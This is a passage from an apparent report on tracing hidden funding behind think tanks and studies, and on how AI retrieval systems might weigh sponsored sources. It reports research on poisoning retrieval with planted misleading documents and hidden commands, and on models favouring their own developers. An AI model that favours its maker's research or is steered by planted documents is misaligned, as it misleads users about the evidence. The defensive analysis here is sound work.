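DonorsTrust also gave $3.6 million to six other providers of donor-advised funds, according to the Center for Media and Democracy's *Dark Money Donor Conduit Funneled $195 Million to Right-Wing Groups in 2024* (2025). When one of those providers passes the money on, its tax return will list the provider as the source, and the money will have gone through two anonymous accounts instead of one.

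A single name can also stand for several legal bodies. The International Food Information Council consists of a trade association and a charitable foundation, which file separately. Steele and colleagues tried to tell them apart in the San Francisco archive but gave up because the documents don't distinguish between them. ILSI had 18 bodies at the time of their study, including branches in Mexico, India and South Korea. A search of US tax returns would miss any branch that exists only under foreign law. Academic indexes have similar problems, especially with rare names, such as the name of an intermediary created for one campaign.

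Searching for a name also returns documents that aren't evidence. The search for the International Food Information Council returned 148 documents. Steele and colleagues removed 31 duplicates, 39 irrelevant documents and three purely personal ones, which left 75. A program that counted every match would have made the evidence look almost twice as large.

Other payments leave no trace in any of these databases. If a company hires a think tank's fellow as a consultant, the money goes to the fellow, so the think tank's return won't show it. Open Payments would record it only if the fellow were a clinician and the company made medical products. In-kind help is just as hard to see. The US tax form asks about donated goods worth more than $25,000 in total, but charities don't count donated services as contributions, so a public relations firm could write an institute's reports for free without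 adding to the institute's reported income.

A donor list also doesn't show what the donor asked for. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, received $250,000 for a report on drone exports. Its chief executive sent the proposal to the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates and asked "whether this is what you had in mind", according to emails that the news site The Intercept obtained. The report suggested that American reluctance to sell drones was driving countries such as the Emirates towards China. The tracker could show that the Emirates paid the think tank, but only the emails showed the exchange with the ambassador.

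Most of the databases in the table are American or European. A sponsor in Brazil that pays a Brazilian institute would probably appear in none of them unless the institute lobbied in Brussels or received an American grant. Such gaps are not evidence of how open Brazilian institutes are. In On Think Tanks' survey, Asian and African institutes disclosed more than those in North America, where public registers are much better.

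### What a missing record means

Finding no sponsor in these databases is informative only if the search would probably have found one that existed. Suppose again that an institute has a 30% chance of being captured. If the databases would reveal 80% of captured institutes, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 8%. If they would reveal only 20%, it falls only to about 26%. Tax returns would reveal almost no sponsors of two-month-old websites with no legal entity, so finding nothing there should not change the reader's opinion.

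An institute that refuses to name its donors isn't necessarily captured by them. On Think Tanks notes that institutes under authoritarian governments may fear that officials will use the information to take them to court, although it thinks most North American institutes have no such excuse. Heartland has said it stopped publishing its donors' names because critics used them to attack it instead of debating its ideas. Donors to unpopular causes may sincerely want privacy, but a company with a stake in the result could use the same explanation to hide its funding.

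Some institutes that don't publish their donors will answer questions about their funding. The America First Policy Institute publishes no donor list, but it told Responsible Statecraft that it takes no money from companies, governments or foreign entities. A reader can't verify this from public records, but it is better than no answer.

Disclosure doesn't prove independence. New America publishes a list of its donors and says they don't direct or influence its work. Readers can use the list to examine these relationships, but they have to judge the work separately.

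### Who runs the databases and whom they investigate

Companies and charities file returns whatever their politics, but campaign groups choose whom to profile. The Center for Media and Democracy, which AllSides describes as progressive, publishes SourceWatch and concentrates on corporate and right-wing influence. It classified $195 million of DonorsTrust's 2024 grants as going to right-wing groups. The return that lists those grants also lists $60,000 for Meals on Wheels People, which delivers food to older people, and $6,500 for the Internet Archive. A system that distrusted every DonorsTrust recipient would also distrust these two organizations.

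The Capital Research Center does similar work from the right. It publishes InfluenceWatch, a collection of profiles that focuses on left-leaning groups and their funders. In 2024 the center received $820,600 from DonorsTrust, and the public can't identify the original donors of that money.

Both sides use charities that don't have to name their donors. The Windward Fund's *Form 990* (2025) describes work to raise awareness of conservation and climate issues. Windward is a public charity that, like DonorsTrust, files this form and can withhold its donors' names. A search system that relied on SourceWatch and DeSmog, a site that profiles opponents of climate policy, would be much more likely to find information on DonorsTrust than on Windward.

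The Quincy Institute's tracker counts money from governments and Pentagon contractors, but not from private foundations or rich individuals. Quincy itself began with money from foundations linked to George Soros and Charles Koch, which the tracker would not count. Quincy's choice of categories fits its criticism of US military policy. Its press release, *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026), suggested that the funding might explain why so many think tanks backed the US attack on Iran that February. The tracker can't establish this without comparing think tanks that took such money with those that didn't, and 40% of its sample discloses too little to be put in either group.

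Interest in the subject crosses political lines. Capital Research Center's *Quincy Institute webinar to explore think tank funding* announced that one of the center's senior fellows would join Quincy's panel on the tracker.

U.S. Right to Know investigates food and chemical companies, and its largest early funder was the Organic Consumers Association, which campaigns against genetically modified crops. This funding is a reason to expect it to scrutinize organic producers less. It partly addresses this concern by naming its major donors. For the ILSI study, the researchers also released the full batches of emails, looked for messages that contradicted their findings, and said the collection might be incomplete. Readers can therefore check the group's findings, though they can't tell what records requests to other people would have turned up.

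Unequal coverage can make a model discount one side of a dispute more than the other. Suppose each side has 100 institutes, 30 of them captured. Campaign groups have exposed 24 of the captured institutes on one side and 6 on the other, without making any false accusations.

| | Closely watched side | Lightly watched side |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed institutes | 24 | 6 |
| Captured but not exposed | 6 | 24 |
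| Chance that an unexposed institute is captured | 8% | 26% |
| Bayes factor for its "safe" verdict | 3.2 | 2.2 |

The last row uses the invented reviewers from the earlier example, where an independent verdict had a factor of 4 and a captured one had a factor of 1.09. A model that discounted only exposed institutes would give the full factor of 4 to 76 institutes on the first side and 94 on the second, although the two sides are equally captured. It should trust an unexposed institute more if it is on the closely watched side, because people have looked for its sponsor and found none.

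Real disputes may not be symmetrical. Brulle and colleagues argue that conservative foundations have paid for lasting institutions with a consistent message, while progressive ones have tended to fund separate, short-term projects. If so, there may be more to find on one side, and a model that discounted both sides equally would be making a different mistake. Someone would have to search equally hard on both sides to learn whether there is more to find on one of them.

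The researchers' sample shows why lists from campaigners and political networks need checking before use. They began with 508 organisations drawn from earlier academic lists, DeSmog's list of climate denial groups and the US members of two free-market networks. After review, they excluded the 380 that had shown no engagement with climate change. Most of these may well have come from the networks rather than DeSmog, but a program that treated membership of any of the lists as evidence would have wrongly counted three-quarters of the organisations as part of the campaign against climate policy.

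## Using funding information in a retrieval system

A funding lookup sometimes shows that a product's maker paid for a document the system has fetched. The system can then respond in five ways. It can exclude the document or rank it lower, which limits what the model reads. It can label the document or give the model instructions about it, which changes how the model reads it. It can also name the sponsor and let the user decide how much to discount the document.

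| Action | What goes in | What changes | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the source | A list of barred or approved sites | The model never sees the page | Loses sound evidence, especially where few other pages exist | New sites aren't on the list, and other pages carry the same claim |
| Lower it in reranking | A number for each source or type of source | Fewer of its pages reach the model | Someone has to set and update the numbers | A front group gets the number meant for a policy institute |
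| Label the text | A credibility level or funding note beside each document | The model can give the claim less weight | Extra text, and perhaps extra training | The model ignores the label, or the label is wrong |
| Tell the model to consider incentives | An instruction | The model may question convenient claims | Longer reasoning, and more doubt about good sources | Nothing in the text reveals the incentive |
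| Tell the reader who paid | A checked record of the funding | The reader can apply a discount | Space in the answer | Readers discount too much or too little |

### Excluding and demoting sources

Excluding sources from a retrieval system works well for sites that invent experts or impersonate newspapers, but poorly for sponsored research, much of which is sound. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) explains that a service can trust a curated collection, but the collection can't cover every question. In June, the rating service NewsGuard (2026) launched a chatbot that draws only on 12,000 publishers its journalists have vetted. Vetting publishers doesn't reveal who paid for the studies they report, however.

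*AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026) cites a survey in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their pages, so excluding more sites may leave a system with few sources. It also may not change the answer, as the Global Disinformation Index found when it barred sites from Claude's search results.

Demoting a source is gentler. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests a simple formula:

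score = similarity to the question × reliability of the source type

The researchers chose the reliability numbers by judgment, giving 0.95 to peer-reviewed work, 0.90 to government pages, 0.70 to organisations' reports, 0.50 to blogs, 0.35 to unknown sources and 0.30 to AI-generated text. They tried the formula on ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of misleading documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two questions, even though their labels correctly marked them as AI-generated or user-generated.

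A sponsor's document would do better than those planted documents. The ghostwritten glyphosate review appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, so it would have received a score of 0.95. A blog post exposing the ghostwriting would have received 0.50, so it would have had to match the question 1.9 times as well to rank level with the review. A fixed score also doesn't reflect whether a document's conclusion helps or hurts its funder.

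### Labelling documents for the model

Labels keep the document in view and let the model decide what to do with it. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, developed an early version called credibility-aware generation. They found that models made little use of credibility labels without training, so they trained some to do so:

1. A search program scores how well each document or sentence matches a question, and sorts it into high, medium or low credibility.
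2. GPT-3.5 receives the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and writes an explanation that refers to the labels.
3. A smaller model trains on about 15,000 of these examples until it can produce such explanations from the question and the labelled documents alone.

For the tests, the researchers also lowered the relevance level of outdated documents, then labelled each document with the lower of its relevance level and its source's reliability. A highly relevant page from an unreliable source was therefore labelled "low".

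One test used 480 news-quiz questions with four options each, so random guessing would score 25%. Three-quarters of the articles that the models received were fakes that other language models had written to support a wrong answer.

| Model | Without labels | With labels | With labels and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23% | 41% | Not trained |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 32% | 61% |
| Llama 2 7B | 18% | 21% | 44% |

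Training clearly helped, but it is less clear whether labelling documents is better than discarding the low-rated ones. Pan and colleagues argue that it is, because a system that discards documents will lose useful ones whenever a label is wrong. Their trained Llama model beat every model that read only the documents left after discarding, but that comparison mixes the effect of labels with the effect of training. Among untrained models, which allow a fairer comparison, ChatGPT did better with labels on six of seven tests, while Mistral did better with discarding on five of seven.

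When the researchers replaced the search program's labels with perfect ones, the trained Llama model's score rose by an average of 14.4 percentage points on three tests, but nobody could label hidden funding that accurately. Labels on a ten-level scale did worse than labels on a three-level scale in 12 of 16 comparisons. This suggests giving a model a short note, such as "the product's maker paid for this review", rather than a precise-looking score.

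These models are very old, and current ones may need no special training to use a label. The study's training labels measured relevance, so it doesn't show how a model would respond to a note about funding. Telling a model to consider a source's motives takes even less work, but in the experiments described earlier, this only partly helped and could make models doubt good advice too.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

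Someone has to supply the numbers or labels in the methods above. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, tried to calculate them from the sources themselves:

1. The system writes questions that check facts stated in the documents.
2. A model answers each question from one source at a time, or replies that it doesn't know. A filter removes answers that the source's documents don't support.
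3. Every source starts with the same voting weight, and the answer with the most weight wins.
4. The system sets each source's reliability, *w*, to the share of its answers that matched the winning ones.
5. It converts *w* into a new voting weight, *v* = *Nw* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources, and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

When a user asks a question, the system consults the four most reliable sources that have relevant documents and takes a weighted vote. With 1,000 sources, this took about nine model calls per question instead of 1,000, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

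The method answered 55.8% of questions correctly in a test with nine artificial sources, seven of which gave false information 90% of the time. A simple majority vote answered 32.7% correctly, and ordinary retrieval answered 29.4%. The method did as well as a version that knew each source's true reliability.

Two good sources could prevail over seven bad ones because the bad ones seldom agreed with one another. The researchers' test picked one of nine wrong answers at random each time an unreliable source gave false information, whereas sources with a common funder would agree.

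Suppose that a company funds seven of nine sources, and that 20 of 200 checking questions concern its product. All nine sources answer the other 180 correctly. On the 20 product questions, the funded sources give the company's wrong answer and the two independent sources give the right one. The first vote goes seven to two for the company, so the funded sources get a reliability of 1 and the independent sources get 0.9. Their voting weights become 8 and 7.1. On a question about the product, the company's answer now wins by 56 to 14.2, a wider margin than before. If the system uses only the top four sources, it will never consult the independent ones.

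Hwang and colleagues also tested their method on real claims by two politicians and an account on X, using Google News to check them. Its reliability estimates were within eight percentage points of the figures established by fact-checking. Many news organisations check what politicians say, and they don't all have the same funder. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is harder to apply to specialised topics, which have few references to compare. With so few references, a sponsor can dominate these topics cheaply.

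Later methods share the weakness. *CrEst* (2025) estimates each document's credibility from how closely its meaning matches the other documents'. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) spreads trust between related documents, and its experiments used artificial contradictions.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to filter malicious documents out of a retrieval system. One model answers the question from each document separately, and a second model marks the pairs of answers that contradict each other. The system then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and prefers the set with higher-ranked documents if there is a tie. The paper proves that a malicious document becomes very unlikely to be kept as the number of documents grows, provided that the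 attacker controls at most a fifth of them and the second model makes few mistakes.

A fifth of ten search results is two pages, so the guarantee would not cover a sponsor behind seven of them. The system would probably keep those seven and drop the independent pages as outliers. A page that reports only selected true findings might not contradict the others, so the system could keep it even if it were the only sponsored page. Shen and colleagues designed the system to stop planted falsehoods and hidden commands, which tend to produce answers that stand out.

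Voting works better if the system groups sources by funder and gives each funder one vote. The seven sponsored sources in the example then get one vote against two from the independent sources. But the system needs to know who funds each source, and it can't learn that from agreement among the documents.

### A procedure for a disputed health question

This proposed procedure combines the evidence in the earlier sections. No study has tested it as a whole. It is for questions on which sources disagree and someone profits from the answer, such as whether artificially sweetened drinks help people control their weight. The example uses the 31 reviews on that subject described earlier.

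1. Identify who gains from each answer. Sweetener makers gain if the drinks help, and their competitors gain if they don't.
2. Look up who backed each review. The system reads the funding statement and the authors' declarations, then searches databases for any intermediary they name. It records the backing as known, suspected or unknown, along with the evidence and its date.
3. Group the reviews by funder. The sweetener industry paid for four and its competitors for four. Ten had other declared funding, and 13 disclosed none. The system should also note which reviews share authors or rely on the same trials.
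4. Weigh each group as a whole, and consider which way it leans. All four sweetener-funded reviews were favourable and all four competitor-funded ones were unfavourable. If both groups behaved like the captured reviewers in the earlier arithmetic, the first would multiply the odds that the drinks help by 1.4 and the second would divide them by 1.4, so the two would cancel out. A review that went against its funder's interest would keep nearly full weight.
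5. Look for evidence from outside the interested groups. Seven of the ten reviews with other funding were favourable, as were eight of the 13 that disclosed none. The system should then find the trials behind them and check whether the answer changes when it leaves out each funder's work.
6. State the known funding in the answer.

The answer might read: "Most reviews without declared industry funding favour these drinks for weight control. All four reviews paid for by sweetener makers agree, and all four paid for by their competitors disagree. Another 13 didn't disclose their funding." The system should then describe the size of the effect in the best trials, since a count of favourable reviews doesn't measure how much weight users might lose.

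An answer's wording should depend on how good the funding evidence is. If the sponsor appears in a grant list, the answer can state the link as a fact. If only a journalist or campaign group alleges the link, the answer should name whoever alleges it. If a search finds no funding information, the answer should mention that only where readers would normally expect a disclosure. Funding does not justify calling the claim false in any of these cases.

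The extra searches would take time and money, but ChatGPT already ran nearly 12 searches per answer with one reasoning model. A system could also store what it learns about an institute and reuse it, as long as it checks for new filings.

The procedure needs experimental testing because it could fail in several ways. A model might group sources wrongly, miss a front group in step 2, or treat a small donation as proof that the donor controls the source. Users might read a funding note as an accusation and dismiss good evidence. A first experiment could use invented products, so that models couldn't know the answers from training, and hide a common funder behind some of the sources. Researchers could compare the procedure with ordinary retrieval on how often each answers correctly, how often it wrongly discounts honest sources, and how much it costs to run. They would also need to show the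 answers to people and measure how much their beliefs changed.

### What developers' rules ask for

Developers' published rules favour reliable sources but leave most of the method for weighing sources unspecified. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, tells models to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites.

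In its guidelines for the people who rate its search results, Google asks them to find out who is responsible for a site and what independent sources say about it. It also warns them that a product review by the manufacturer or a paid promoter is less trustworthy because of the conflict of interest. Google uses the raters' scores to help assess its search system, but the scores don't directly set a page's rank.

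A hidden sponsor can pass all these tests if its pages look reliable. The rules rely on the model or rater to recognise an unreliable source, but Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models hardly adjusted their answers to a source's reliability.

### Reliability ratings beside the answer

NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its browser extension could show its ratings next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. NewsGuard's journalists score each site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, and the company also reports on the site's ownership and financing. The extension is not part of either chatbot and, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), costs $4.95 a month.

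The rating appears after the model has written its answer, so it can't change what the model read or how firmly it stated a claim. It also applies to a whole site, so a newspaper with a high score keeps that score when it reports a study without mentioning the sponsor.

NewsGuard's analysts tested the need for such labels in an audit that Politico published in September. They asked seven chatbots about US election topics covered by 12 partisan sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, that look like local newspapers. Of 168 answers, 81 (48.2%) cited at least one of the sites, and only one identified a cited site as partisan. ChatGPT cited them in 17 of its 24 answers and Grok in seven. The left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the left-leaning networks had also published much more often.

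NewsGuard sells a remedy for the problem it measured, and 24 answers per chatbot are too few to rank the products. The researchers also chose topics that the sites covered, so the 48.2% figure doesn't apply to election questions in general. These limitations don't explain the near-total absence of warnings as easily.

Chatbots can point out a claim's origin without an extension. In a test by NPR and NewsGuard, researchers asked how many people had signed an online petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president. ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Models can probably flag a sponsor more easily when many people have already written about it. Chinese state media are well documented, but the website of The Alaska Independent, a partisan publication,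 was registered only in May 2026.

### Who may rate sources

A system that uses outside ratings depends on the rater's judgment and ability to stay in business. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, demanded documents from the ratings company NewsGuard as part of an investigation into alleged advertising boycotts of conservative websites. The FTC also reached a settlement with merging advertising groups that barred them from doing business with NewsGuard.

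NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, calling the agency's investigation retaliation for its journalism, according to Bloomberg Government's *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts* (2026). The FTC accuses NewsGuard of trying to suppress conservative speech, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In court, the agency argued that it was investigating collusion in digital advertising and that NewsGuard couldn't show retaliation. Law360's *NEWSGUARD TECHNOLOGIES v. FEDERAL TRADE COMMISSION et al* adds that the FTC accused NewsGuard of misrepresenting remarks by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson.

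The FTC later withdrew its demand for documents. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* describes the withdrawal as a victory for free speech and compares the case with that of Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media. In August 2025, a court had blocked a similar FTC demand to Media Matters after finding a retaliatory motive.

NewsGuard has had less success in court. Judge Dabney Friedrich denied it a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Her ruling did not settle whether the FTC had retaliated. In June, NewsGuard asked the appeals court to reverse the decision (MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026)). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges have since questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the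 harm it suffered.

The FTC may also judge chatbots' answers directly. In July 2026 it invited comments on a draft policy statement about AI accuracy. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a fierce critic of the FTC, argues that the policy would let the agency punish AI companies for answers it considers "woke". A developer that demotes sources by a secret method would struggle to show that its choices were sound if it faced such a charge.

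Ratings can also depend on contestable definitions. Siskind's memo is an audit by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank in Washington. In October and November 2025, FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, each ending with "Cite your sources." It found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of the responses.

FDD's own regional experts decided which outlets were state-aligned. They left out the BBC, which has state funding, because they considered it editorially independent. They included Al Jazeera because of its Qatari government funding, its links to the ruling family and Qatar's lack of press freedom. The models directed users to Al Jazeera 52% of the time, so moving it to the BBC's category could sharply lower the total share of answers that cited a state-aligned outlet. The size of the drop would depend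 on how many of the answers citing Al Jazeera also cited another outlet on the list.

Someone can reasonably distrust Al Jazeera on Qatar and still find its reporting on Ukraine useful. FDD's measure treats both cases the same. It counts an answer with many links even if only one leads to a listed outlet, and it doesn't measure whether the answer repeated propaganda. Siskind acknowledges that the answers were often more balanced than the pages they cited.

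A difference between two figures can easily look like bias, as one of the memo's examples shows. ChatGPT wrote that Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza and linked to an Al Jazeera article whose headline put "no-go zones" at 70%. The figures may refer to different dates, and a no-go zone may not be the same as an area under military control, though Siskind treats the difference as a serious factual conflict.

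Siskind recommends that AI companies compile their own lists of state-aligned media, rank those outlets lower when independent sources exist, and label them. Labelling is the safer part of this advice because users can see a label and disagree with it. Siskind repeated the 57% figure in CyberScoop's *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence*, so a system that finds both articles should count them as one source.

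Another rater, Forum AI, was even harsher. It asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and judged that 90% of their answers on elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Only about 36% contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), so more than half of the answers failed only on bias or sources, where raters have more room to disagree.

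A record that a company paid for a report is easier to check than a rating of the report's credibility. A retrieval system can store the payment as a fact, with the source that documents it, and store any rating as the opinion of a named rater. It can also show when raters disagree.

### False accusations about funding

If retrieval systems discount sources with hidden sponsors, people gain a reason to invent sponsors for their opponents. A company could publish pages claiming that its academic critics take money from a competitor, and it would only need to get the claim into search results, not convince a journalist.

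Suppose that 30% of institutes are captured, and that accusations appear online against 60% of captured institutes and 20% of honest ones. An accusation then has a Bayes factor of 3 and raises the chance of capture from 30% to 56%. If opponents learn this and start accusing 60% of honest institutes as well, the factor falls to 1 and an accusation carries no information. A system that kept using the old factor would discount every accused institute too heavily, and 70% of those institutes would be honest.

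A retrieval system should respond to an accusation of hidden funding by searching for records, and should not lower the source's weight because of the accusation alone. A tax return, a signed contract or the funder's own grant list is much harder to fake than a web page. The system should count several pages that repeat one allegation as a single piece of evidence, since Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can outweigh a source's credibility.

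False links can also arise by mistake. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet, had to explain that it was not connected to the similarly named Alaska Independent, which a partisan group backs. A program that matched names loosely could list that group as a backer of the Juneau outlet. Models can also introduce errors. When FDD asked Claude to pick out the state-aligned outlets from a list, Claude missed Iran's Press TV and added Cuba's Prensa Latina, which wasn't on the list.

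A true statement about funding can also mislead. Calling the Internet Archive "DonorsTrust-funded" because of a $6,500 grant would suggest a dependence that the amount doesn't support. An answer should give the size and date of a payment, and its share of the recipient's income if known. Developers should also show users the evidence for any funding claim and give organisations a way to correct the record.

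### When the developer is the funder

AI companies pay for research about AI, and their models then summarise it for the public. A developer gains if its model treats favourable studies of its products as independent, or mentions a rival's funding more readily than the developer's own.

According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who have received its funding or fellowships. Some academics with substantial company funding have edited or reviewed research relevant to their funders. Comparing funding lists like Meta's with authors' declarations could reveal omissions, as it did for Coca-Cola.

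Some authors now disclose their funding and other ties in enough detail that a retrieval system could use the information. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a checklist for authors to disclose ties to companies with a financial interest in language models, whether or not they think the ties affected the research. It covers money, free computing, access to models, jobs, shares and relatives at those companies. One author declared a job at a bank. The authors reported that a Swiss public grant had covered about $70 of model use and that no AI company had supported the work.

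Evidence on whether models favour their developers is mixed. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in word-association tasks, models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than those of competitors. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested judgments by asking models how likely it was that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035, varying which company a post on the subject tagged. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same estimates when the post tagged OpenAI as when it tagged nobody. Neither experiment shows how a model weighs a study that its developer paid for.

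Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should assess Anthropic's conduct and products as candidly as anything else, except that it should weigh the harm its own actions could do to the company. Writing the rule down makes the intended behaviour clear, but outsiders still need to test whether Claude follows it.

An AI developer with commercial ties to publishers may have a financial reason to cite some outlets more than others. AI companies are negotiating licences with news organisations, and in November 2025 Al Jazeera announced that it was in talks with Google about a partnership on AI and journalism. Users can't account for this incentive unless developers disclose their agreements.

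Researchers could test for this favouritism by adapting the funding-statement experiment proposed earlier. They would use studies of AI products and name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, a public agency or nobody as the funder. A model would show favouritism if it gave more weight to studies funded by its own developer than to those funded by a rival with the same stake in the result. Researchers without money from any of the companies should run the test.
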